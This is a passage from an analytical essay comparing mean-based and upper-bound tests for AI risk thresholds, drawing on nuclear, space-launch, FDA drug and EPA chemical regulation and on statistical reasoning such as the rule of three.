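Multiplying mean failure probabilities can understate the mean risk when the same uncertainty affects several components. Suppose a plant has two pumps of the same type, and both have the same failure probability, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 9.9 percent. The mean chance that both fail is the average of 0.1 percent squared and 9.9 percent squared, or 0.49 percent. Squaring the mean failure probability of 5 percent gives only 0.25 percent, about half the correct figure. The NRC expects operators to account for this effect, which it calls the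 state-of-knowledge correlation, or to show that it is unimportant.

The NRC considers the mean adequate for handling uncertainty about parameters, such as a pump's failure rate, but not uncertainty about the model's structure or the hazards it leaves out. Operators have to identify plausible alternative assumptions that would make the result less acceptable, then test them or explain why they do not apply. The result should generally still meet the guidelines under those assumptions.

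If the calculated risk is far below the guideline, a qualitative argument may be enough to address hazards missing from the calculation. If it is close to the guideline, the operator needs a convincing case that those hazards are insignificant, and sometimes has to do more analysis. Operators must also preserve several layers of protection, partly to guard against unforeseen failures. When uncertainty is high, the NRC expects them to introduce changes more slowly or in phases.

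The NRC calls the lines between its categories "intentionally blurry" and keeps discretion over the final decision, so a mean below the guideline is only part of the case for approval. An AI developer who cited this precedent for comparing a mean with a threshold, but didn't test alternative assumptions, would be following only the easiest part of it.

### The launch precedent

US rules for commercial space launches limit expected harm directly. Under the federal regulation *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* (eCFR), a launch must not expose the public to more than 0.0001 expected casualties, an average of one casualty per 10,000 launches. This limit covers falling debris, toxic releases and distant blast effects together, but excludes people in aircraft and workers at neighbouring sites, who have separate limits. The probability that any individual member of the public becomes a casualty must also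 not exceed one in a million.

In 2014, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a combined limit of 0.0001, expressed to only one significant digit. An estimate of 0.00014 would therefore round to the limit. This precision is sensible for an estimate of such a rare event, although it allows some launches with a calculated risk above 0.0001.

Launch operators must account for uncertainty when they calculate expected casualties, although the limit itself does not specify a percentile or confidence level. Their method must be detailed enough to show that the launch meets the limit, "accounting for all known sources of uncertainty", and the FAA must accept the means of compliance. The results must either agree with past accidents, tests or other valid benchmarks, or be more conservative.

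A new rocket, like a new AI model, has no track record. If a vehicle has flown fewer than twice, the operator must take into account earlier flights of other vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances. This stops an operator from assuming that its first rocket will be unusually reliable.

The regulations also include a safeguard that does not depend on the probability of failure. Operators must protect against "high consequence events", and can do so by showing that no reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and would injure five people. It adds only 0.00005 expected casualties to the launch, half the overall limit. But if it happens, the expected number is five, which is 5,000 times the 0.001 limit. The operator would then need a system to abort the flight, or would have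 to convince the FAA that the vehicle has demonstrated enough reliability.

This combination suits a regulator who accepts averages for ordinary risks but does not want to rely on a very low failure probability when the consequences would be severe. An AI developer could similarly require certain safeguards for any model that could help cause mass deaths, however unlikely its analysts thought such misuse was.

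### The weight of remote scenarios

A common objection to the expected-value test is that the mean can depend mostly on the part of the distribution with the least evidence. Suppose analysts assign a 99 percent probability to a model causing an average of $1 million of harm a year and a 1 percent probability to it causing $10 billion. The mean is about $101 million, almost all of it from the second scenario. If that scenario's probability were 0.1 percent, the mean would be about $11 million. The model would fail a $50 million limit under the first estimate and pass under the second, and there may be no data that could show which probability is right.

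Extreme severity makes this worse. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper about safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), notes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity in a standard risk assessment appear infinite. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is infinite, so every model with any such chance would fail the test, whether it was very dangerous or nearly harmless. Counting deaths avoids the infinity, but a one in a billion chance of killing eight billion people is still eight expected deaths.

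Defenders of the mean can reply that it is supposed to be sensitive to remote scenarios. A rule that ignores even one of them can leave out nearly all the expected harm. The 95th percentile in the example is $1 million, far below the mean, and it would stay there even if the disaster were ten times as expensive.

I think this reply would be stronger if it also supplied the missing evidence, and it doesn't.

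The developer can at least report the probability at which the verdict would change, which here is about 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200. Reviewers may find it easier to argue about whether the scenario's probability is above or below 0.5 percent than to agree on an exact figure. If they cannot settle even this, the mean does not justify a confident pass. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to let risk thresholds inform their decisions but not determine them until risk estimates become more reliable.

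### What the mean leaves out

A mean of 5 percent looks the same whether it comes from thousands of observations or from a guess. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for frontier AI, draws on the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Replacing that uncertainty with a single figure could give a false impression of knowledge.

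Someone who accepts the derivation's premises can answer that the difference does not matter for an immediate choice about a single event, but it does matter when deciding whether to do more research. Suppose the limit is 6 percent. If the attack's probability is known to be 5 percent, another study cannot change the decision. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 9.9 percent, a good study has an even chance of showing that the developer should hold the model back. A developer should therefore report the distribution as well as the mean. Raman and colleagues recommend further work with a larger sample whenever the confidence interval overlaps the threshold.

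The distribution still leaves out events that nobody has thought of, which *Dark Speculation* describes as a deeper problem for frontier AI. Raman and colleagues also warn that relying only on probabilistic risk assessment could lead analysts to focus on dangers that have meaningful probability estimates. Following Koessler and colleagues, they recommend stricter thresholds when an analysis covers fewer kinds of harm. For instance, if the listed scenarios account for only half the total harm, the limit for those scenarios should be half the limit for the total. But the NRC says the size of an unanalysed contribution is difficult, if not impossible, to determine, so the correction would itself be a judgement.

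### Ambiguity aversion

Many people dislike unknown odds even when the average is the same. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) contains the classic example. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, whether the bet is on red or black.

No single set of probabilities can explain both preferences. Someone who prefers the known urn for red must think red has less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown urn, and someone who also prefers it for black must think the same of black. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add to 100 percent. Economists call this preference for known odds "ambiguity aversion."

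Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned it into a formal rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). Their decision maker has a set of probability distributions instead of one, judges each option by its worst expected result across the set, and chooses the option whose worst expected result is best.

Suppose the evidence shows only that the higher attack probability, 9.9 percent, has a 30 to 70 percent chance of being correct. The mean then lies between about 3 and 7 percent. If the limit is 6 percent, a developer who weights both values equally would get a mean of 5 percent and pass the model, but one who follows the maxmin approach would use the worst mean, 7 percent, and fail it. If the set of distributions included every possible weighting, the worst mean would be 9.9 percent, the top of the range. The result therefore depends on which distributions someone chooses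 to include.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that a person facing the unknown urn could toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. The chance of winning would then be exactly 50 percent, whatever the urn contained. This argument is good for urns but does not transfer well to AI risk. The public suffers the damage only if an attack happens, so it can't toss a coin to decide whether to bet for or against one.

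Ambiguity aversion also doesn't always favour caution. Suppose a model would help defenders as well as attackers, and the probability of a serious attack is between 0.1 and 9.9 percent if the developer releases it and between 2 and 12 percent if the developer withholds it. If every weighting is allowed, the maxmin rule favours release, because the highest probability of an attack is 9.9 percent with release and 12 percent without it. A threshold test based only on the risk from releasing the model would leave out the risk from withholding it.

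A regulator who wants to respect the public's dislike of unknown odds can set a lower limit for poorly understood risks without changing the estimate. Raman and colleagues suggest a similar policy for areas such as healthcare and lending, where regulators could prohibit some uses of AI when risk estimates are very uncertain, even before the risk reaches a critical level.

### Developers who estimate their own risk

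A developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to report a low mean. Koessler and colleagues note that setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that a high risk is acceptable, but gives it more reason to produce a low estimate. In the example with the $10 billion scenario, lowering one subjective probability from 1 percent to 0.1 percent cut the mean by about 90 percent.

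An underestimate of the risk could go undetected for years. If a developer reports a yearly attack probability of 1 percent when the true figure is 5 percent, there is still a 60 percent chance that ten years will pass without an attack.

A developer can also lower its estimate through its choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines when they measure the risk that a model adds. If ten successive models each added 2 percentage points of risk compared with their predecessors, each would stay under a limit of 3 points, but together they would add 20. Raman and colleagues warn against comparing a model with its predecessor for this reason, especially when the developer publishes the model's weights, since nobody can effectively withdraw them.

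These problems also affect the upper bound, which a developer could lower by choosing a narrower distribution or leaving out a scenario. Under either test, someone other than the developer therefore needs to check the inputs. The NRC's guide requires procedures for independent review, verification or checking of the calculations. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compared the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries and found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk, companies had to demonstrate that they met it, and government or third-party inspectors checked compliance. It found that AI companies mostly governed themselves and that no outside body had a continuing mandate to check them.

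## The upper-bound test

The upper-bound test passes a model only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its risk is below the threshold, so the developer needs evidence that rules out nearly all values above the threshold. If there is little evidence, the interval is wide, and even a harmless model will probably fail.

### Why the burden of proof falls on the developer

The upper-bound test is equivalent to a standard hypothesis test in statistics. A researcher starts with an assumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only when the data would be very surprising if it were true. Here the null hypothesis is that the model's risk is at or above the threshold, so the model counts as intolerable until the developer has enough evidence to reject that hypothesis.

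Take the invented trial in which 12 of 100 novices succeeded with the model's help, and suppose the limit on the success rate is 18 percent. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary between repeated trials, is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or 3.25 percentage points. The upper bound is the estimate plus some multiple z of the standard error, so the model passes if

12 + z × 3.25 < 18

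which is the same as

(18 − 12) / 3.25 > z

The left side is 1.85, so the estimate is 1.85 standard errors below the limit. If the true rate were exactly 18 percent, about 3.2 percent of trials would give a result that low or lower. A hypothesis test would therefore reject the assumption that the model is intolerable at the 5 percent level but not at the 2.5 percent level.

A one-sided 95 percent upper bound uses z = 1.645 and comes to 17.3 percent, so the model passes. A two-sided 95 percent interval leaves out 2.5 percent at each end, so its upper end is a one-sided 97.5 percent bound, which uses z = 1.96. That bound comes to 18.4 percent, so the model fails. A company that promises to test "the 95 percent upper bound" should say which one it means.

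A regulator could also reverse the burden of proof by presuming that the risk is tolerable. It could then stop a model only if the lower end of the interval was above the limit. With a limit of 10 percent, the model in the example would pass even though the best estimate of its risk is 12 percent, because the lower end of the interval is 5.6 percent. A model would also pass if its developer ran no trial.

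Developers sometimes reverse the burden of proof by accident when they report that a model gave "no statistically significant uplift". Suppose a trial finds an uplift of 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 12. The result is not significant, because the interval includes zero, but it does not rule out an uplift above a limit of 10. A much larger trial might find an uplift of 1 point, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.5, which is statistically significant but far below the limit.

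Raman and colleagues warn against setting an intolerable-risk threshold so low that any statistically significant increase would cross it, since this would punish developers for measuring carefully. But they do want developers to bear the burden of proving that their models are safe, an approach they call affirmative safety.

With a 97.5 percent bound, a model whose risk is just above the limit has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing the test. This does not mean that 97.5 percent of the models that pass are safe. If developers submitted 1,000 models, all just above the limit, about 25 would pass, and all 25 would be intolerable. A developer that ran 20 separate trials of one such model would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one pass, so a regulator needs to see every trial.

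With a credible interval, the result can also depend on the prior. The two intervals calculated earlier for these 12 successes have upper ends of 20 and 13 percent, and the model would pass only with the second.

### Heart risk in diabetes drugs

Medical researchers use this kind of test in non-inferiority trials to try to show that a new treatment is not worse than the alternative by more than a margin chosen in advance. *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, applied the idea to new drugs for type 2 diabetes. People with diabetes already have an elevated risk of heart disease, and the agency wanted companies to show that a drug would not raise that risk unacceptably.

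The guidance used the risk ratio, which is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients on the new drug divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 1.3 means 30 percent more events. The upper end of the two-sided 95 percent interval put a drug into one of three zones:

| Upper end of the interval for the risk ratio | What FDA recommended |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or above | Collect more data, if necessary in a large safety trial, before applying for approval |
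| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | If the benefits justify approval, generally run a further trial afterwards to show that the upper end is below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | If the benefits justify approval, a further heart trial is generally unnecessary |

The middle zone let patients have a promising drug while the company gathered the stronger evidence. This saved a lot of time, because a tighter bound takes far more data. If two equal groups have about the same number of events, the upper end is roughly

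risk ratio × e^(3.92/√N)

where N is the total number of events and e is about 2.718. If the observed ratio is exactly 1, a company needs about 45 events to bring the upper end below 1.8 and about 224 to bring it below 1.3. But a harmless drug can have a ratio above 1 by bad luck. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, its maker would need about 122 events for the looser bound and 611 for the tighter one.

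FDA also considered the estimated ratio itself. It told companies that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval were below 1.8. The interval for a ratio extends by the same factor above and below the estimate, so an estimate of 1.5 with an upper end of 1.8 has a lower end of 1.5 × 1.5 / 1.8 = 1.25. The drug would pass the upper-bound test even though the data were good evidence that it caused at least 25 percent more events.

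The agency also asked for trials to include older and sicker patients, and for an independent committee to judge the events without knowing which treatment each patient had received. It asked companies to describe their statistical methods in a protocol and combine the results of their mid-stage and late-stage trials, which makes it harder to pick out one lucky result.

FDA withdrew this guidance in March 2020. *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), FDA's draft replacement, explains that none of the completed heart trials found an increased risk of ischemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow), and that some found a reduction. The draft replaces the two bounds with minimum amounts of testing, including 1,500 patients who take the drug for at least a year and 600 with established heart disease. If a drug's early trials raise a concern, FDA can still ask for data on enough events to rule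 out a particular risk.

Requiring the bounds was useful even though the trials found no dangerous drugs. FDA could relax the requirement only because companies had run the trials, which also showed that some of the drugs protect the heart. An AI developer could ask for similar treatment after a series of models had passed, but it would have to argue that the next model resembles the earlier ones. This is difficult if the next model is much more capable.

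The test also leaves out what people lose when a regulator withholds something useful. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA gives too much weight to the error of approving a harmful drug compared with the error of withholding a good one. The 2008 guidance addressed this partly through its assessment of benefits. Raman and colleagues give benefits a smaller role in AI. They think no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, but they want regulators to explain how to weigh benefits against risks below that level.

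### Cancer-causing chemicals

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used upper bounds in a different way, to estimate how strongly a chemical causes cancer. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes and criticises the method. Regulators often worry about lifetime risks of 1 in 10,000 or less, which are too small to observe in a group of laboratory animals. Scientists therefore expose animals to much higher doses and extrapolate down to the doses that people receive.

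EPA's assessors found the curve that best fitted the animal data. They then replaced its slope at low doses with the steepest slope consistent with the data at the 95 percent confidence level. Nichols and Zeckhauser write that this usually doubled or tripled the estimated risk and sometimes increased it by several orders of magnitude.

The risk analyst Adam Finkel defended the practice in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989). In his example, 2 of 50 rodents in an experiment develop tumours. The best estimate of the risk is 4 percent, but a true risk of 10 percent could easily have produced the same result. (The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is about 12 percent.) Since these experiments are slow and expensive, nobody is likely to repeat them often enough to find the true risk.

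Finkel also shows that the best estimate can be very unstable. He compares two rodent experiments that are identical except for one tumour. At a low dose, their best estimates of risk differ by a factor of 174, but their upper bounds differ by only 25 percent. A regulator who relied on the best estimate could therefore reach a very different conclusion because of a single tumour.

The statistical bound was only one of EPA's cautious choices. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, the agency also used results from the most sensitive strain of animal, counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones, and converted doses from animals to humans by surface area instead of weight. For mouse data, the conversion alone made the estimated risk about 13 times higher. These choices gave some protection against errors in the model, which a statistical interval would not cover, but they also meant that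 nobody could say what confidence level the final figure had.

Finkel admits that a rule of using the highest result discourages research. If a company knows the regulator will use only the most alarming animal study, it has little reason to pay for another one, because a new study can only make its position worse. A rule that judged AI models by their highest score across all dangerous-capability tests would discourage testing in the same way. An upper bound calculated from the combined data encourages further testing, because it usually falls as the sample grows.

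EPA replaced its 1986 guidelines with new *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005).

### The rule of three

Sometimes a developer's tests turn up no failures at all. Suppose testers try 300 times to get past a model's safeguards and never succeed. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

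(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean attempts, the upper bound is about 1 percent.

| Limit on the chance of failure per trial | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

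These figures are for a one-sided 95 percent bound. For the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval, the 3 becomes 3.7. If a single failure occurred, the developer would need about 4.7 million trials, instead of 3 million, to get the one-sided bound below one in a million.

An upper bound that sounds low may still be too high if many people try to misuse the model. If 3,000 test attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.1 percent. If people then try to misuse the model a million times a year, the test results are consistent with as many as 1,000 successes a year.

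When a regulator's only evidence about a type of catastrophe is whether it has happened, the upper bound falls too slowly to be useful. After one year without a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly probability is 95 percent. After ten such years it is still 26 percent, even if the technology has not changed. It would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to get the bound below 1 in 1,000.

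Switching to the mean would not solve this problem. If an analyst initially treats every probability as equally likely, the mean after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), about a third of the upper bound. Getting it below one in a million would still take about a million clean trials. Justifying a lower figure with less testing requires other knowledge, such as an understanding of how the system fails.

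Developers can use such knowledge by dividing the failure into parts. Suppose an attacker has to defeat three safeguards, and each goes through 300 separate trials without failing. The upper bound on each safeguard's failure rate is 1 percent, and multiplying the three bounds gives one in a million after only 900 trials. The chance that all three bounds hold is at least 86 percent, so the developer would need more trials to keep 95 percent confidence. The multiplication is also valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the same trick defeats all three, the chance of a complete failure could be close to 1 percent, or 10,000 times as high.

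The trials must also resemble real attacks. If testers send 3,000 slight variations of one prompt, the attempts are not independent and may provide little more evidence than a single trial. The rule of three also gives no bound on the success of methods that the testers missed, however many clean trials there are.

The upper-bound test is therefore much more practical for something like uplift, as Raman and colleagues suggest, than for the yearly probability of a catastrophe. Every novice in an uplift trial provides some information, whether or not they succeed.

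### Choosing the confidence level

No statistical principle makes 95 percent the right confidence level. In the trial with 12 successes, the one-sided upper bound is 16.2 percent at the 90 percent level, 17.3 percent at 95, 19.6 percent at 99 and 22 percent at 99.9. With a limit of 18 percent, the trial passes at the first two levels and fails at the other two, so a developer who could choose the level after seeing the data could determine the result.

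Finkel replies that every way of summarising an uncertain risk with one number involves a value judgement. An analyst who reports the median treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, while one who reports the 95th percentile treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate. Critics who prefer a "best estimate" are therefore making a value judgement too.

He is right that nobody can avoid choosing a confidence level, but this doesn't show that 95 percent is a good choice. Someone has to decide how much worse it is to release an intolerable model than to hold back a tolerable one, and the answer may differ between fraud and biological weapons. The regulator can at least fix the level in advance, together with the limit, so that developers can't choose a convenient one afterwards.

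If the level of conservatism is fixed, the developer's penalty for uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates, and the regulator does not have to relax the rule. Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, distinguishes this level, such as the 95th percentile, from the amount of conservatism, which is the distance between the upper bound and the central estimate. In the novice trial, for example, quadrupling the sample cuts this distance from 6.4 points to 3.2.

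### Harm beyond the bound

An upper bound doesn't show how bad the values above it are. The model in the earlier example has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm a year and a 99 percent chance of causing $1 million. Its 95th percentile is therefore $1 million, which would easily pass a test against the $50 million limit.

A regulator can respond by raising the confidence level. At 99.5 percent, the upper bound in the example is $10 billion, and the model fails the test. But the same problem then arises for any disaster with a probability below 0.5 percent.

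A regulator could instead average the values in the worst part of the distribution, a measure financial analysts call the expected shortfall. In the example, the worst 5 percent consists of the 1 percent chance of $10 billion and a 4 percent chance of $1 million, so the average is about $2 billion. The model fails, and a more expensive disaster would raise the average, as it should. But this average is as sensitive to remote scenarios as the mean is, so a regulator who uses it loses much of the upper bound's resistance to disputes about those scenarios.

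### Uneven caution

Nichols and Zeckhauser mainly criticized the EPA for being more cautious about some risks than others. They imagine two chemicals, A and B, where A is twice as dangerous as B. If analysts overestimate the risk of A by a factor of two and that of B by a factor of ten, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator might then ban B, which would increase the overall risk if people switched to A.

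Their real example is EPA's 1985 decision to reduce lead in gasoline. Critics warned that this could increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. EPA had estimated the harm from benzene by extrapolating from workers' exposures to concentrations more than 1,000 times lower. Its estimate for lead covered only effects seen at or near existing exposure levels, and its figure for adult deaths left out women and nonwhite men. Directly comparing the two estimates was therefore biased against reducing lead.

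The bias did not affect the decision. Even the cautious method produced an estimate of fewer than four cancer cases a year from benzene at service stations, while reducing lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. Further analysis suggested that benzene emissions would probably fall anyway. The example shows how a distortion could arise, but it isn't evidence that one did much damage.

Finkel accepts that the problem is serious. He calls it a paradox that applying the same cautious rules everywhere produces estimates that are not equally cautious. If analysts always assume that someone lives at the edge of a waste site, the estimate will be nearly right for some sites and far too high for others. One estimate might have a 1 in 10 chance of being too low and another only a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the regulator would not know which was which. However, he doubts that removing the caution would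 necessarily fix the ranking. The experiments that differed by one tumour partly support him, since best estimates could rank two equally dangerous chemicals very differently. But Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend the mean, which need not be as unstable as the best-fitting value.

In his 1994 paper, Finkel proposes that EPA choose cautious but plausible models, calculate the uncertainty in their inputs, and then openly choose how conservative to be. This would let regulators apply the same percentile to every risk, but it would not completely remove the distortion. Two risks could each have a mean of 10 deaths a year, but a 95th percentile of 20 for the well-studied risk and 38 for the poorly understood one. A regulator who ranked them by their upper bounds would give priority to the poorly understood risk.

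Finkel wrote the paper for a committee of the National Research Council, which did not reach a consensus to endorse his principle. The committee's report also contains a reply, *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, which favours the best available science and central estimates over what it calls conservative value judgements.

The objection is much stronger against ranking risks by their upper bounds than against using an upper bound as a condition for release. An AI developer could require every kind of risk to pass the upper-bound test and still use mean estimates to decide whether its next safety project should be about cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The developer would then report both figures, which would also address Nichols and Zeckhauser's concern that policymakers who always receive inflated estimates will learn to discount them.

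### Cautious inputs that compound

The upper-bound test can become far stricter than anyone intended if analysts take an upper bound for each input and multiply the results. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that if a risk is the product of five independent factors, doubling the expected value of each produces an estimate 32 times the expected risk.

The effect on percentiles is easiest to see with lognormal factors. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, and analysts often use this distribution when an estimate could be off by some multiple in either direction. Suppose four independent factors each have a median of 1 and a standard deviation (sigma) of 1 in their natural logarithms. Each factor then has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 0.37 and 2.7.

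The 95th percentile of one factor is e^1.645, or about 5.2. Multiplying four of these gives e^6.58, or about 720. The true 95th percentile of the product is e^(1.645 × 2), or about 27, because the variances of the four logarithms add up to 4, so the standard deviation of their sum is 2.

| | One factor | Product of the four factors |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 95th percentile | 5.2 | 27 |
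| Four 95th percentiles multiplied together | | 720 |

The figure of 720 is 27 times the true 95th percentile of the product and nearly 100 times the mean. It is the 99.95th percentile, so calling it a 95 percent bound would greatly understate its confidence level.

Critics of EPA sometimes exaggerated this effect. Finkel describes their argument that if each input has a 5 percent chance of being too low, the chance that the final estimate is too low is 0.05 raised to the power of the number of inputs. With four inputs, that would be 1 in 160,000. The true figure in the lognormal example is about 1 in 2,000, because one very high factor can push the product above the estimate even when other factors don't exceed their own estimates.

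Finkel adds in his 1994 paper that for very uncertain quantities, the 95th percentile may be no higher than the mean. If every input is like this, multiplying the 95th percentiles does not overstate the expected risk. This is correct, but it requires enormous uncertainty. A lognormal factor would need a sigma of about 3.3, which puts the 95th percentile at more than 200 times the median. In the example with a sigma of 1, the mean of each factor is only at its 69th percentile, so Finkel's point does not justify the figure of 720.

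Analysts can avoid the problem by combining the inputs with Monte Carlo sampling and then taking the upper percentile of the product. That percentile still depends on how the inputs are related. If the four factors always rose and fell together, the 95th percentile of the product would be 720 after all.

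## When the two tests disagree

The upper end of a confidence interval for a risk usually lies above the mean, so the upper-bound test is usually harder to pass. The expected-harm test is harder when most of the expected harm comes from outcomes too improbable to move the upper end.

Suppose analysts estimate a 96 percent chance that an AI model will cause no deaths and a 4 percent chance that it will cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. The mean is 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 deaths a year. The 95th percentile is zero, because the probability of no deaths is above 95 percent. If the limit is 10 deaths a year, the model fails the expected-value test but passes a one-sided 95 percent upper-bound test.

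If the analysts raised the probability of the disaster from 4 to 6 percent, the mean would rise from 40 to 60, but the 95th percentile would jump from zero to 1,000.

As long as harm can't be negative, the 95th percentile is never more than 20 times the mean. At least 5 percent of the probability lies at or above the 95th percentile, so those outcomes alone add at least a twentieth of that value to the mean. The mean, however, can exceed the 95th percentile by any factor, because making a disaster with less than a 5 percent chance even worse raises the mean without moving the percentile. A regulator who switches from the mean to the 95th percentile can therefore make the test up to 20 times stricter or weaken it by any amount.

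### Estimates that span orders of magnitude

Real estimates rarely have only two possible values. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats harm as lognormal because it is positive and may range over orders of magnitude. For a lognormal risk with median m, where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm,

mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

95th percentile = m × e^(1.645σ)

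The second formula holds because the 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The mean is above the median because an estimate that is ten times too low misses far more harm than an estimate that is ten times too high adds. The exponent of the mean contains σ squared, so the mean eventually overtakes the percentile as σ grows. They are equal when

σ²/2 = 1.645σ

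which gives σ = 3.29. At that point the 95th percentile is about 50,000 times the 5th, a range of 4.7 orders of magnitude.

Take two models, each with a median risk of 0.01 expected deaths a year:

| | σ = 2, limit of 0.1 | σ = 4, limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.074 (pass) | 30 (fail) |
| 95th percentile | 0.27 (fail) | 7.2 (pass) |

When σ is 4, about 99 percent of the expected harm comes from values above the 95th percentile. Half of the total expected harm comes from values above 89,000 deaths a year, which have a combined probability of about 1 in 32,000. A Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 draws would have a 73 percent chance of producing no values that high, and in that case its average would typically be around half the true mean or less. Its estimate of the 95th percentile would still be fairly accurate.

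The mean also depends on how far the analysts let the distribution extend. If they were sure that the model could not cause more than 1,000 deaths a year and replaced every higher value with 1,000, the mean would fall from 30 to about 6, while the 95th percentile would stay the same. The model would then pass both tests.

A risk model can reach a sigma as large as 3.29 by multiplying several uncertain inputs. If four independent lognormal inputs each have a sigma of 1.645, their product has a sigma of 3.29. Each input would then have a 5 percent chance of being more than 15 times its median, which is a plausible amount of doubt about the number of future attackers, for example. In SaferAI's study, Murray and colleagues found that experts' estimates of quantities such as attackers and damage varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. The variation also increased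 as the benchmark tasks became harder.

The study's estimate for ransomware attacks on small businesses was probably less extreme than this. A little over three-quarters of the sampled values were below the mean. A lognormal distribution with exactly three-quarters of its values below the mean has a sigma of only 1.35 and a 95th percentile 3.7 times the mean, so the upper-bound test would be stricter. The expected-harm test is more likely to be the stricter one for rare catastrophes than for ordinary crime.

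They are also more likely at lower confidence levels:

| Confidence level of the upper bound (one-sided) | Sigma above which the mean is larger | Ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile at that sigma |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 1.05 | 32 |
| 90 percent | 2.56 | 4,600 |
| 95 percent | 3.29 | 50,000 |
| 99 percent | 4.65 | 4.4 million |

Testing a 70 percent upper bound is often a weaker rule than testing the mean, even when the estimate is only moderately uncertain.

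### Confidence in a safety claim

Engineers who certify safety-critical software face the same problem. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) considered systems that must work when called upon, such as a nuclear reactor's protection system. An expert may be unable to give a full distribution for the probability of failure but willing to claim that it is below some value y, with doubt x, the expert's probability that the claim is false.

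They worked out the highest mean that is consistent with such a belief. If the claim is true, the worst possible failure probability is y. If it is false, the worst possibility is that the system always fails, a probability of 1. The worst-case mean is therefore

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If the expert is 99 percent confident that the failure probability is below 0.001, the mean failure probability could be as high as 0.011, which is 11 times the claimed limit. The expert's 1 percent doubt accounts for nearly all of that mean. At 95 percent confidence, the mean could be as high as 0.051.

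An expert who needs the mean to be below 0.001 could make a stronger claim, such as that the failure probability is below 0.0001. But Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that the expert would need 99.91 percent confidence in that claim. A mean below 0.00001 requires more than 99.999 percent confidence, and they doubt that any real expert would express that much confidence or be believed.

A false claim doesn't usually mean that the system always fails. If the expert could be certain that the claim was not wrong by more than a factor of 100, the failure probability would be at most 0.1, and the worst-case mean would be only 0.002. Bloomfield and colleagues mention assumptions of this kind but consider them harder to defend. Whichever assumption is right, the 99 percent confidence doesn't measure how high the failure probability is if the claim is false, and the mean may depend mainly on that.

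They also ran an experiment in which 12 experts assessed a safety function from a European nuclear research project. The experts heard a presentation, asked for more information and discussed their judgements. Three had serious doubts and gave very high failure rates. The rest were about 90 percent confident that the probability of failure was below 0.01, and the mean of their distribution was about 0.01. The safety function was therefore on the borderline under both the mean and a 90 percent bound. It would have passed under a 70 percent bound, which the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 requires for some hardware data.

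For a trial of uplift in percentage points, the same formula is more reassuring. Uplift can't exceed 100 points, so if a developer is 95 percent sure that it is below 10, the mean can't be above

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5

The mean could still be higher than the upper bound, but not by a factor of thousands. In a large trial with a roughly symmetrical interval, the upper bound will be above the mean. The tests that Raman and colleagues describe apply to uplift, so reversals should be much less of a problem for them than for tests of expected deaths.

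A prior that is pessimistic for one purpose can be optimistic for another. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that the worst-case prior for an expected value differs from the one for a confidence bound, and that using either in place of the other makes a system look safer than the evidence justifies.

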